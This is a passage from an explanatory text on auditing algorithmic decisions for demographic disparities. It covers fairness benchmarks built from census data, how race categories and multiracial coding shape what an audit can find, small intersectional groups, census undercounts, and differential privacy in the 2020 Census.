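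The disparities were no smaller in the larger dataset. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 points in the rebuilt 1994 data and 14.8 points in the 2018 data, which has over 30 times as many records. Inflation weakens this comparison, because the $50,000 income threshold was worth less by 2018. About 37% of the people in the 2018 data (ACSIncome) earned more than that, compared with 24% in the 1994 data, and Ding and colleagues had shown how much the threshold matters.

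One conjecture is that no fairness method beats taking the most accurate model available and setting a separate cut-off for each group. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) supports this for equal error rates. Across 11 tasks and more than 11,000 trained models, adjusting the most accurate model in this way could match the best trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates that any other method achieved.

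Folktables is now a standard test. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses 120 tasks built from ACS records. Researchers still choose their own state and threshold, and don't always aim for a typical case. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses Alabama because its measured unfairness is among the highest of any state, while *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses Utah and moves the income threshold to the local median of about $38,000. Both choices are defensible, but the two papers' results can't be compared directly.

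### Hiding labels that are known

Researchers can also use complete records to test methods meant for incomplete ones, which auditors can't do when they have only incomplete records. The researchers hide the race or sex of some people, run a method without that information, and compare the result with what the complete records show.

Ramineni and colleagues tested their bounds this way. They split Adult into a "bank" part without sex and a "census" part with it, leaving one variable in both. They also tried two shortcuts that give a single estimate of the ratio of selection rates. The better one assumes that, among people with the same value of the shared variable, sex is unrelated to the bank's other data. On Adult, it was off by 0.047 and the other shortcut was off by 0.162. On records of criminal defendants, both were almost exactly right. Without the true ratios, nobody could have known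 that the shortcuts worked better on one dataset than the other.

The pattern of errors that researchers add to the labels matters as much as the number of errors. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) swaps the recorded sex in a random 20% of Adult's training records. BISG's errors aren't random in this way, so a method that works with random errors may still fail with BISG labels.

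### An audit run with missing labels

Tomar's *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* examines a later step, in which an auditor compares several models and recommends one. The study used four Folktables tasks (all except travel time) and ACS records from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022. Each task had 28 splits into training and test data. The test data came from a state left out of the training data in 25 splits and from a later period in the other three. Tomar ran each split with five random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, for a total of 560 combinations of task, split and seed.

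In each combination, the auditor could choose between an ordinary model and four fairness methods:

- Reweighing gives some training records more weight, to weaken the link between group and outcome.
- Feature mixing blends records from different states and years.
- Protected-group mixing blends records from different racial or sex groups.
- Threshold optimisation gives each group its own cut-off score, to bring true positive and false positive rates closer together.

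Tomar used four rules to select methods, such as the smallest gap in selection rates or the highest accuracy for the worst-served group. For the equal error rates rule, Tomar considered only methods whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the ordinary model's.

The race and sex labels were then hidden in ten ways. In seven, a random 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 20%, 10% or 0% of people kept their labels. In the other three, people outside the largest race-and-sex group were a quarter as likely to keep their labels as people in it. With 560 combinations and four rules, the ten ways of hiding labels give 22,400 recommendations to compare with those made with complete labels.

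The first diagnostic is how often the recommendation changed:

| Labels kept | Hidden at random | Hidden mostly from smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% | |
| 50% | 29.5% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| 10% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| None | 60.2% | |

Overall, an audit with hidden labels recommended a different method in 37.3% of cases. Tomar's baseline, which reran the audit with every label present and only the seed changed, gave a different recommendation even more often, in 53.8% of cases. Many of the methods perform so similarly that small random differences decide which one the audit recommends.

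The 60.2% figure overstates how often the recommendation changes. Reweighing and protected-group mixing need labels, so without any they produce exactly the ordinary model. The audit then picks between identical models by alphabetical order and counts a different name as a different recommendation. Counting identical models as one lowers the figure to 43.7%.

The comparison with the baseline doesn't show that missing labels do little harm. A new seed also changed which records the audit sampled, while hiding labels did not, so the baseline includes extra variation from sampling. Tomar acknowledges that some of the missing-label results might exceed a baseline measured on a fixed sample. When the choice was limited to three methods, one scenario that kept some labels slightly exceeded even the existing baseline (41.4% against 39.8%). The baseline also depends on the type of model, so an auditor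 can't assume that the 53.8% figure applies to their own.

The second diagnostic measures harm that does not show up when race and sex are analyzed separately. Tomar examined the 31,154 cases in which a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point. In 69.9% of them, the method also widened a gap between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, or lowered accuracy for the worst-served combined group. The baseline rate was 55.0%, calculated from pairs of ordinary models with different seeds.

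Threshold optimisation caused nearly all of the excess, with a rate of 94.2%. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served combined group, so it brought the groups closer mainly by making predictions worse for everybody. Part of that loss arose because its cut-offs were optimised for balanced accuracy, which weights high and low earners equally, while the other methods were optimised for ordinary accuracy. Measured by balanced accuracy, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-served group. An auditor who required accuracy close to the ordinary model's would have rejected 98.3% of these cases. Among the rest, the rate was 61.7%, too close to the baseline to distinguish from it.

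### What a test of a method can show

Tomar hid labels only from the methods, and always used the true labels to measure disparities and choose the best method. The study therefore shows how training and model choice respond to missing labels, but not how far an auditor without those labels would mismeasure the disparity, which is the problem that BISG, bounds and linked records address. Tomar also ignored groups with fewer than 25 test records, which left, on average, only about 12 of the 18 combinations of sex and the ACS race codes.

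An experiment on census records can show that a method fails under known conditions, how much it reduces accuracy, or which of two methods copes better with missing labels. It can't show how a particular lender's or agency's system treats people, because the records contain none of that system's decisions. Ding and colleagues similarly offer the data for comparing methods and warn against using it alone to investigate inequality. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) goes further and lists "contrived prediction tasks" among the known flaws of Adult and other popular datasets. Adult's task, for example, is to predict whether a survey respondent earns more than $50,000, which nobody needs to do in practice.

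### A bank that cites Folktables

A bank that adjusts its credit model with threshold optimisation might tell a regulator that the method works well on Folktables, and it could cite *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) as support. The paper applies the same software to Folktables and to two sets of loan records. On the Folktables income task, the software cut the largest gap in selection rates between racial groups from 30.2 to 7.8 percentage points for one type of model.

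That figure counts only groups with at least 30 test records. The gap rose to 37.3 points when every group was included, because one group had only five people and another had 25. The smaller gap is more meaningful, but it gives the bank no evidence about those groups.

The result also didn't carry over to loans. Narla applied the method to a model that predicted which Lending Club borrowers would default, comparing income bands instead of races. Before the adjustment, the model flagged borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Afterwards, the ratio was 0.97. But the model reached near-equality by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter. It had previously flagged less than 4% of borrowers overall, and only 20% actually defaulted. A lender that followed the new predictions would have turned away about ten times as many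 people. Some of this increase came from a change in how the software set its cut-offs, and Narla did not separate that from the effect of the fairness constraint.

The bank also cannot test its real model on Folktables, because ACSIncome has ten features, including age, education, occupation and hours worked, but no credit history or existing debts. The bank would have to train a different model to predict income instead of repayment, for people who never applied to it for a loan.

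The method also requires each applicant's race, which an American consumer lender generally may not ask for. Using a different cut-off for each race would look very much like disparate treatment. If the bank instead tried reweighing without race data, Tomar's results imply that its model would not change.

The Folktables result is still a reasonable argument for trying the method, and a bad result would have been a reason to avoid it. But to show the regulator whether it approves Black and white applicants at different rates, the bank has to provide records of its own decisions and some evidence of the applicants' race.

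## How census categories shape what an audit can find

Data on race sorts applicants into categories, and an audit can find disparities only between groups that the categories separate. Suppose a lender approves 75% of applicants of European descent and 50% of applicants of Middle Eastern descent, but records both groups as white. If 40 of its 1,000 white applicants are Middle Eastern, it approves 720 + 20 = 740 white applicants, or 74%. The 25-point gap lowers the white approval rate by only one point, and an auditor who has only those records can't detect the gap.

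An audit that uses American census data can miss disparities affecting people with Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds. When a form has no category for them, they tend to report their background within the white category, according to the Census Bureau (2024).

### The American standard

Statistical Policy Directive 15 sets the race and ethnicity categories for US federal data, including the census and civil rights reports. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in 1977, largely because agencies had new civil rights laws to enforce. The directive treats the categories as social and political, not as biological definitions of race.

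A 1997 revision split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). That left five racial categories: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, and white. People could now choose more than one, and a separate question covered Hispanic origin. The census and the ACS also offer "Some Other Race" because Congress requires it.

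Many Hispanic people found no race on the list that fit them. In the 2020 Census, 43.5% of Hispanic people either gave no race or were classified as Some Other Race alone, as OMB (2024) noted when it again revised its directive on race and ethnicity data. An auditor comparing Black and white Hispanic people therefore has no usable race data for over 23 million Hispanic people.

The 2024 revision replaces the two questions with one that lists seven categories: the five races, Hispanic or Latino, and Middle Eastern or North African. Someone who ticks only "Hispanic or Latino" has given a complete answer. Agencies must also collect more detailed categories, such as Vietnamese or Haitian, unless they get an exemption.

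OMB relied heavily on a 2015 Census Bureau test that covered 1.2 million homes. People did not always choose a new category when an outsider might expect them to. When offered a Middle Eastern or North African box, 12.6% of Armenian respondents, 8.0% of Sudanese respondents and no Somali respondents ticked it. Most Somali and Sudanese respondents chose Black. Many of them have names of Arabic origin. A résumé screener that marked down such names would therefore harm people in at least two categories, and neither category's average would show the full effect.

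Some commenters feared that the single question would undercount Black Latinos. The 2015 test found no significant difference in their numbers between the two formats, but in later interviews, about half the participants ticked only Hispanic or Latino, although they had also ticked Black when they signed up. Small changes in wording also affect answers. In one test, fewer people chose multiple groups when the instructions included the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group", and OMB later dropped it.

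### Where the revision stands in late 2026

The 2024 standard is in force, but the main surveys don't yet use it. In September 2025, OMB confirmed that the revision remained in effect but extended two deadlines (OMB, 2025). Agencies have until September 28, 2029 to bring existing data collections into line, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In March 2026, OMB gave them another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans for doing so (OMB, 2026).

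The Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) announced a plan to switch the ACS to the new categories in 2027. In May 2026 the bureau cited OMB's latest delay and kept the 1997 categories, but said it would continue to plan for the new ones. It had confirmed the switch as recently as April, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026), and supporters of the revision suspect the decision was political. OMB failed to act on a similar proposal in 2017, which bound the bureau to the 1997 categories for the 2020 Census, according to Anderson's *The latest FRN on the ACS and PRCS* (2026). The 2030 census may have no race question if the government adopts a September 2026 proposal described in KFF's *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census* (2026).

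New federal forms should already use the seven categories, but the ACS figures that serve as auditors' benchmark still use the old ones. An auditor can count Middle Eastern applicants as white again to match the benchmark, but nobody can recover how a person who ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" would have answered the old race question. Methods that infer race from names and addresses also use the old categories, so BISG can't estimate anyone's probability of being Middle Eastern.

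### People who report more than one race

Even with fixed categories, the auditor has to decide where to put people who chose more than one. Suppose a lender approves 75% of its white applicants. It also approves 50 of the 100 applicants who report Black alone and 35 of the 50 who report Black and another race.

| Group compared with white applicants | Approved | Approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
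| Black alone | 50 of 100 | 50.0% | 25.0 points |
| Black alone or in combination | 85 of 150 | 56.7% | 18.3 points |
| Black and another race | 35 of 50 | 70.0% | 5.0 points |

The lender's decisions are the same in every row. The choice of definition can also decide whether a result crosses a legal threshold. If the white approval rate were 70%, the ratio of selection rates would be 0.71 for "alone" and 0.81 for "alone or in combination". American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

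OMB recommends using "alone or in combination" to capture everyone who might face a given experience, such as discrimination. That is a good reason to use it in an audit, but the 18.3-point figure averages two quite different experiences. Reporting the other two rows as well lets readers see the difference.

An agency has to apply the same rule to every category in a table, so if the 50 applicants are all Black and white, they must also count as white "in combination". With 1,000 applicants who are white alone, the white rate becomes 785 / 1,050 = 74.8% and the gap becomes 18.1 points. The overlap has little effect here because the white group is so large.

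Whether an audit counts only people who report a single race or everyone who reports that race matters a great deal for American Indians and Alaska Natives. The 2020 Census counted 3.7 million people who reported that category alone, about 1.1% of the population, and 9.7 million who reported it alone or in combination, about 2.9%. If 2% of the people in an image generator's output are American Indian or Alaska Native, the group's share is almost twice its census share under the narrow definition and about a third below it under the broad one. Another common practice is to put everyone who reports several races into one "multiracial" group. OMB warns that this can remove over half of the people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native from that category, and tells agencies not to use this approach by itself.

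Civil rights reports have also long counted anyone who answers Hispanic as Hispanic only, whatever their race. A Black Dominican counts as Hispanic and not as Black, so if an employer turns her away because she is Black, her rejection raises the Hispanic rejection rate. The 2024 directive ends this practice by requiring agencies to treat all seven categories alike. OMB also withdrew its 2000 guidance on classifying multiracial people in civil rights enforcement, which had generally counted someone who was white and one minority race in the minority group. A disparity tracked over many years of reports may therefore jump in the year an agency changes its coding.

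### Self-identified race, perceived race and ancestry

The 1977 directive required agencies to classify a person of mixed background by how others saw them, using "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community". Self-identification became the preferred method in the 1997 version and remains so in the current one, though one member of a household may still answer for the rest. When nobody can ask the person, the directive allows a federal agency to use existing records or an observer's judgement.

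These methods can give different answers for the same person because they measure different things. A woman with one Black grandparent may call herself Black, look white to a landlord and have mostly European ancestry. The measure an auditor needs depends on what the decision-maker or the AI system responds to.

Perceived race matters most where someone reacts to a face, a voice or a name. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, note that racial labels assigned by observers are generally less accurate than people's own, but can suit a small, carefully made dataset when the discrimination probably depends on appearance. Suppose landlords accept 80% of the people they take to be Black and 90% of everyone else. If they perceive only 80 of every 100 self-identified Black applicants as Black, they accept 64 + 18 = 82 of the 100. An audit by self-identified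 race would find a gap of 8 points, while the gap by perceived race is 10.

Airbnb, the home-rental company, chose to measure perceived race for this reason. In a 2015 field experiment on its site, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky sent hosts otherwise identical requests under different names. Hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42% from guests with distinctively Black names. In 2020 Airbnb began its own measurements, with advice from civil rights groups. Staff at an outside contractor look at a guest's first name and profile photo and record the race they perceive. Airbnb keeps these labels separate from the guests' accounts and uses them only to calculate group results. For 2021 it reported that guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of their attempts to book and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%. The failure rates were therefore 5.9% and 8.6%,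 so guests perceived as Black failed almost 50% more often.

The method only approximates what a host sees. Since 2018, Airbnb has hidden the guest's photo until the host accepts a request, so the contractor may perceive something the host could not. Auditors also can't tell from the labels whether guests who regard themselves as Black, but whom strangers don't perceive as Black, have a different experience.

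Appearance matters less when a credit model uses only income, debts and an address. The model can still disadvantage Black applicants through the effects of segregation and inherited poverty, and family history may be more informative about those effects than appearance or the race someone marks on a form. The Black category includes both descendants of people enslaved in the United States and recent immigrants from Nigeria. When OMB asked whether agencies should collect data on descent from enslaved people, supporters pointed to research showing differences in income and wealth. Opponents, including some civil rights groups, worried about verifying the answers and about confusion that might make Black people harder to count. OMB left the question for further research. Until someone collects that data, an auditor can't tell whether a credit model treats the two groups differently.

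Genetic ancestry is different again. For a decision like the warfarin dose discussed earlier, a census category is a poor substitute for testing the genetic variants.

Self-identified race is usually the best choice for comparing a group's share of a system's decisions with its share of the population, because census figures are also based mostly on self-identification. If the decision data use race as labeled by an observer while the benchmark uses self-identified race, the mismatch can make a disparity appear where treatment was equal, or hide one that exists.

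### Categories in other countries

The French census has no race question, in line with a 2007 Constitutional Council ruling that studies of diversity could use objective facts such as names, birthplace or nationality, but could not be based on ethnic origin or race. The census does record people's birthplace and, since 2025, has included an optional question about their parents' birthplace. An auditor could use these data to compare the children of Algerian immigrants with other French people, but not to distinguish Black from white Parisians whose parents were also born in Paris.

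Researchers can partly work around the restriction by asking people how others see them. France's Defender of Rights, the country's equality watchdog, did this in a 2017 survey. About 80% of young men who said others saw them as Black or Arab had been through a police identity check in the previous five years, compared with 16% of other respondents. Some of that difference reflects age and sex, but a survey that identified groups only by birthplace could have missed much of it.

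The Dutch audit of student grants had a similar limit. Its categories went back only to the parents' birthplaces, so the grandchildren of Moroccan immigrants generally counted as Dutch. If officials picked students partly by name or appearance, some of the students they singled out would be in the comparison group, and the measured disparity would be too small.

India's main problem is the opposite one, how to reduce a vast number of answers to usable groups. Since independence, its censuses have recorded caste or tribe only for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the groups the constitution singles out for protection. The last published count of all castes, from the 1931 census, listed 4,147. A separate national survey in 2011 let people answer freely and produced over 4.6 million different names, many of them clan names, surnames or variant spellings. The government never published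 the caste results from that survey. It plans to ask everyone's caste in the 2027 census, with the main count due in February of that year.

Indian surnames often indicate caste, so an AI system that screens job applicants could well discriminate by caste. An auditor can compare the system's output with census shares for the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, but not for the Other Backward Classes, a very large official category of disadvantaged castes. The new data could change that, but if officials publish only a total for the whole category, the figures still won't show differences between its landowning castes and its poorest ones.

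The 2021 census of England and Wales was the first to include a question on gender identity. People aged 16 and over could choose to answer, "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" About 45.7 million people did, and 262,000 of them, or roughly 0.5% of everyone aged 16 and over, said no. The share who said no was surprisingly high among people with poor English, which suggested that some had misunderstood the question. In September 2024 the statistics regulator removed the results' accredited status at the request of the Office for National Statistics, which now labels them "official statistics in development".

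Errors like this distort the figures for a small group far more than for a large one. If 1 in 500 of the people who answered had said no by mistake, that would make about 91,000 wrong answers, or 35% of all no answers. Suppose a lender used the same question in a customer survey and had the same error rate. If it approved 50% of transgender applicants and 70% of everyone else, the group that answered no would have an approval rate of 0.65 × 50% + 0.35 × 70% = 57%, and the measured gap would be 13 points instead of 20.

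### Small intersectional groups

Finer categories reveal more disparities only if enough people fall into each one. Having too few people in a group becomes a serious problem when an auditor combines characteristics, for example to examine Black women separately from Black men and white women.

There is a good reason to do so, because looking at one characteristic at a time can miss a disparity completely:

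| Approved | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60% |
| White | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 60% |

This lender approves Black and white applicants at the same rate, and men and women at the same rate, but its approval rate is 20 percentage points lower for Black women than for white women. An American court considered a similar problem in 1976, in a lawsuit that Black women brought against General Motors over layoffs. The court would not let them combine race and sex in a single claim, and it rejected their sex discrimination claim because the company had hired women, although those women were white.

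Now suppose an auditor has 10,000 applicants, of whom half are women. To keep the arithmetic simple, 12% of the women are Black, 30% of those are over 50, and 15% of those have a disability. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for an approval rate of around 50%:

| Group | Applicants | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| Black women | 600 | ±4.0 points |
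| Black women over 50 | 180 | ±7.3 points |
| Black women over 50 with a disability | 27 | ±18.9 points |

Each extra characteristic shrinks the group, and the margin of error doubles each time the group shrinks to a quarter of its size. To measure the last group to within five percentage points, the auditor would need about 384 people in it, and therefore more than 140,000 applicants overall. Extra characteristics also multiply the number of comparisons. Seven racial categories, two sexes, four age bands and disability make 7 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 112 groups. If the lender treated them all alike and the auditor tested each at the usual 5% level, five or six would probably show a statistically significant disparity by chance.

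OMB says small samples are often the main barrier to publishing statistics on a specific group, because they make the figures less precise and people easier to identify. Its detailed categories therefore cover the largest populations within each broad category, which favours groups that were already the easiest to measure.

Combining small groups makes the figures more precise but can hide the disparity the auditor is looking for. Under the directive, an agency that has to merge categories should label the result with the full list of groups, not as "other". Pooling several years of decisions keeps the groups separate, but the system may have changed during that time. A statistical model can also estimate a small group's rate partly from similar groups. For Black women, this works well if their results can be roughly predicted from those of Black people and of women, and badly if they can't,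 as in the table above.

An auditor who can run the system can do better by choosing the test cases. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to get enough darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people of both sexes. They tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A random sample of customers might have included too few darker-skinned women to establish this difference. The approach doesn't work for past decisions about real applicants, because the auditor can't add more of them.

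### Is race the kind of thing a column can record?

Andrus and Villeneuve describe demographic categories as "an attempt to collapse complex social concepts into categorical variables", a problem that larger samples would not solve. In their account, being Black in the United States means being subject to generations of oppression by governments and other institutions, as well as having dark skin. A column headed "race" leaves that oppression out and encourages analysts to treat race as a self-evident, inherent characteristic. They accept that such data can help to establish unfairness, but argue that the mismatch between the categories and people's actual, often fluid membership of groups can undermine the work from the start.

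People do not always give the same answers about race and Hispanic origin from one census to the next. When Liebler and colleagues linked the 2000 and 2010 census records of 162 million Americans, they found that about 6% had changed the race or Hispanic origin they reported. The changes were concentrated in certain groups, such as American Indians and people who had reported several races. Most people who reported only Black or only white gave the same answer again. Changing answers are therefore a serious problem for an audit of the groups where they are concentrated, but a modest one for a comparison of Black and white applicants.

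The history also affects what an auditor adjusts for. In the lending example at the start, 10 points of the 15-point gap came from group b's weaker repayment prospects. If earlier exclusion from good jobs and cheap credit caused those weaker prospects, the 10 points are connected to race, even though the lender's model did not cause them. An auditor who thinks of race as a trait separate from income and debt might see no connection. Reporting the gap both before and after adjustment avoids building either view into the result.

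The main reply to the critique is that crude categories have exposed serious disparities. The American tax study divided people only into Black and everyone else, and the Dutch student data grouped families from countries as far apart as Morocco and China under "non-European background", yet both showed large disparities in whom the authorities chose to check. Waiting for a more detailed account of identity would have left both practices in place for longer.

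That reply holds for disparities that an audit finds, but not for those it misses. Leaving aside chance and mislabelling, a gap for a category means that at least one subgroup has a gap, because if every subgroup had the same approval rate as the comparison group, the category would too. But a subgroup can have a gap even when its category has none. Suppose a lender approves 45 of 50 Indian applicants and 30 of 50 Hmong applicants. Its approval rate for "Asian" applicants is 75%, the same as for white applicants in the earlier example, although the Hmong rate is 15 points lower.

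The critique also matters more when someone tries to close a measured gap. The lender in the earlier example would have to approve about 28 more of the 150 applicants who reported Black, alone or in combination, to match the white approval rate of 75%. It could do this by approving all 15 multiracial applicants it had refused and only 13 more of those who reported Black alone. The gap for the combined category would disappear, but the approval rate for applicants who reported Black alone would be 63%, still 12 points below the white rate.

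## Errors and privacy protection in census counts

Even with suitable categories, an auditor can have the wrong number of people in each. A census misses some residents and counts others twice, people move after census day, and statistics offices alter or withhold small counts to protect privacy. These errors are mostly small for a whole country, but in a neighbourhood they can be large enough to change an audit's result.

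### Checking the count

To estimate how many people a census missed, a statistics office interviews a separate sample of households some months later and looks for each person in the census records. The United States calls this the Post-Enumeration Survey. Suppose the census counted 950 people in an area, but 50 of those records are duplicates or belong to people who lived elsewhere, which leaves 900 correct ones. The survey finds 800 residents, and 720 of them (90%) are in the census. If the census also reached 90% of the people the survey didn't find, then:

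True population = 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000

Net undercount = (1,000 − 950) ÷ 1,000 = 5%

The census missed 100 people here, but the 50 wrong records offset half of those omissions in the total. Errors also offset each other on a large scale in 2020. The survey estimated a net undercount of 0.24% for the whole United States, too small to distinguish from zero, but it also estimated 18.8 million omissions. The Census Bureau had made up for some of these with imputed records.

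The calculation assumes that people the census missed were no harder for the survey to find than anyone else. But people who avoid census-takers will probably avoid survey interviewers too, so the method tends to understate the undercount. For children under five, the survey found a net undercount of 2.8%, while the Bureau's separate estimate from records of births, deaths and migration was about 5.4%.

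The small national figure also conceals errors in opposite directions:

| Group | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | 4.88% undercount | 5.64% undercount |
| Hispanic | 1.54% undercount | 4.99% undercount |
| Black, alone or in combination | 2.06% undercount | 3.30% undercount |
| Asian, alone or in combination | About zero | 2.62% overcount |
| White alone, not Hispanic | 0.83% overcount | 1.64% overcount |

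South Africa's undercount is much larger. Its follow-up survey found that the 2022 census had missed about 31% of the population, including well over half of white and of Indian or Asian residents, so the poorest groups aren't always the most undercounted. Statistics South Africa scaled up its published figures to compensate, so each person counted represents about 1.45 people on average. An auditor who uses those figures is relying on the follow-up survey almost as much as on the census. The demographers Tom Moultrie and Rob Dorrington have advised caution in using the adjusted figures.

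### What an undercount does to a measured rate

Suppose a police algorithm flags 1,000 members of a group in a city where the census counted 20,000 of them. The flag rate appears to be 5.00%. If the census had a net undercount of 5%, the true population is 20,000 ÷ 0.95 = 21,053, and the true rate is 4.75%. If the undercount were 31%, as in South Africa, and the count had not been adjusted for it, the true rate would be 3.45%.

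When an auditor compares two groups, census errors in opposite directions add up. If an algorithm actually flags 5% of Hispanic residents and 5% of white residents, the rates calculated from the 2020 counts are 5.26% and 4.92%, a ratio of 1.07 despite equal treatment. A measured ratio that close to 1 is weak evidence of a disparity, but an undercount could produce a ratio of 2 only if the census missed about half the group.

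The error has the opposite effect when the census share is a benchmark for representation. Hispanic people were 18.7% of the 2020 census count, but about 19.7% of the population after correcting for the undercount. A generator that showed 18.7% Hispanic people would seem to match the population but would show about 5% too few Hispanic people.

Errors and privacy protection in census counts affect rates such as the number of stops, patrols or predictions per resident. They do not affect an audit that divides approvals by applicants, because the number of applicants comes from the lender's own files.

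Nobody publishes correction factors for neighbourhood counts. The 2020 survey was too small to give reliable estimates below state level, and the states differed widely, from a 5.04% undercount in Arkansas to a 6.79% overcount in Hawaii. Applying the national Hispanic figure to one tract in Houston would be little better than a guess. Using the American Community Survey (ACS) instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the Bureau weights its responses to match population estimates based largely on the census.

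### Old and inaccurate counts in BISG

An undercount of a group has only a small effect on BISG if it is the same everywhere. The method uses each area's share of a group's national population, which doesn't change if the census missed 5% of the group in every area. The undercount does change the shares in the surname list. If a surname really belonged to equal numbers of Hispanic and white people, a 4.99% undercount of Hispanic people and a 1.64% overcount of white people would put the Hispanic share at 48.3% instead of 50%.

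Undercounts that vary by place distort estimates more than uniform ones. If the census missed 20% of Hispanic residents in one tract and 5% nationally, the tract's counted share of the national Hispanic population would be 84% of its true value (0.80 ÷ 0.95). A resident's estimated probability of being Hispanic would then fall from, for example, 60% to about 56%.

Age is the larger problem in neighbourhoods that are changing. Take the earlier example of a surname that is 50% Black and 45% white, in a tract where BISG gave a probability of 0.82 for Black. Since the census, half of the tract's Black residents have left and its white population has tripled:

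| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname share | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tract's share of group, at the census | 0.00010 | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |
| Tract's share of group, now | 0.00005 | 0.00006 | 0.00004 |
| Probability from the old count | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Probability from a current count | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

When white people move into a mostly Black neighborhood, an auditor who infers race from an outdated census count will label many of them Black. If the newcomers are richer than existing residents and the lender approves them more often, this error raises the measured approval rate of the group labelled Black and makes the gap between Black and white approval rates look smaller. With an outdated count, the auditor will also fail to identify Black families who are moving into a mostly white suburb.

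Some census counts are misleading even when they are new. The U.S. census counts prisoners as residents of the place where they are imprisoned, so a rural tract can appear to have many Black residents although hardly any of them could apply for a local mortgage.

As of December 2026, the newest ACS tables for neighbourhoods combine answers from 2020 to 2024. The Census Bureau's *2024 Data Release Schedule* (2025) lists no data for areas smaller than block groups, so the newest figures for single blocks are still from April 2020.

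### How statistics offices protect individuals

A table of totals can reveal a person, like the single student from outside Europe in the earlier example. With enough tables, an attacker can treat each published total as an equation and solve for the individual records. The attacker can then match those records to a commercial file that includes names.

The simplest protections reduce what the office publishes. Coarsening makes figures less specific, for example by rounding them, grouping ages or merging areas. Suppression leaves a figure out, typically when it is below a threshold such as five. Hiding one figure is often not enough. If a table shows that 36 of a block's 40 residents are white, a reader can subtract to recover the missing 4, so the office has to hide a second figure.

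Other methods change the data. In household swapping, the office exchanges the records of similar households in nearby areas. Suppose the only Black residents of a block are a family of four. If the office swaps them with a white family of four from elsewhere, the published table shows no Black residents, although the total is still right. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau relied mainly on swapping from 1990 to 2010. The Bureau kept the proportion of swapped households secret, so auditors couldn't calculate how far the tables might be off.

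Differential privacy is a limit on how much any one person's record can affect what an office publishes. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be the random procedure that turns a dataset into published figures. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every possible set of results S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

So including one person can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. A small ε gives strong privacy. For a simple count, which one person can change by at most 1, the noise described earlier, averaging 1/ε in size, is enough to meet this condition. For a block of 40 people with 4 Black residents, if the office leaves the total alone:

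| ε | e^ε | Average error in the count of 4 | Average error in the Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 people | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 people | 5 points |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 person | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.5 people | 1.25 points |

At ε = 0.5, the noisy count will fall below zero about 7% of the time.

### The noise in the 2020 Census

Federal law requires the Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. The Bureau adopted differential privacy for 2020 after an internal test of its 2010 tables. In the test, it linked census records to commercial datasets and found that it could re-identify more than 52 million people, about one in six, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied that much of the apparent success in reconstructing records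 could have been chance, since a guessed age and sex will often match somebody in a populous block.

The Bureau also chose noise because it allowed more detailed tables, a measurable risk of disclosure, and more openness about the effect on data quality, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*. That openness helps auditors, who can include noise of a known size in a margin of error but can't do so with a secret rate of swapping.

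The 2020 redistricting tables had a total privacy budget of ε = 19.61, spread over many counts and under a slightly looser definition of differential privacy. Since e^19.61 is over 300 million, the formal guarantee is very weak. Desfontaines says the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of privacy, not to obtain a very strong guarantee.

After adding noise, the Bureau adjusted the results so that no count was negative and the blocks added up to their tracts, counties and states. This adjustment introduces a bias that the noise alone doesn't. Suppose a block has no members of a group, and the noise is equally likely to be +2 or −2. Once the Bureau replaces −2 with 0, the published count averages 1 instead of 0. Because the totals have to agree, the Bureau must subtract the extra people from other counts.

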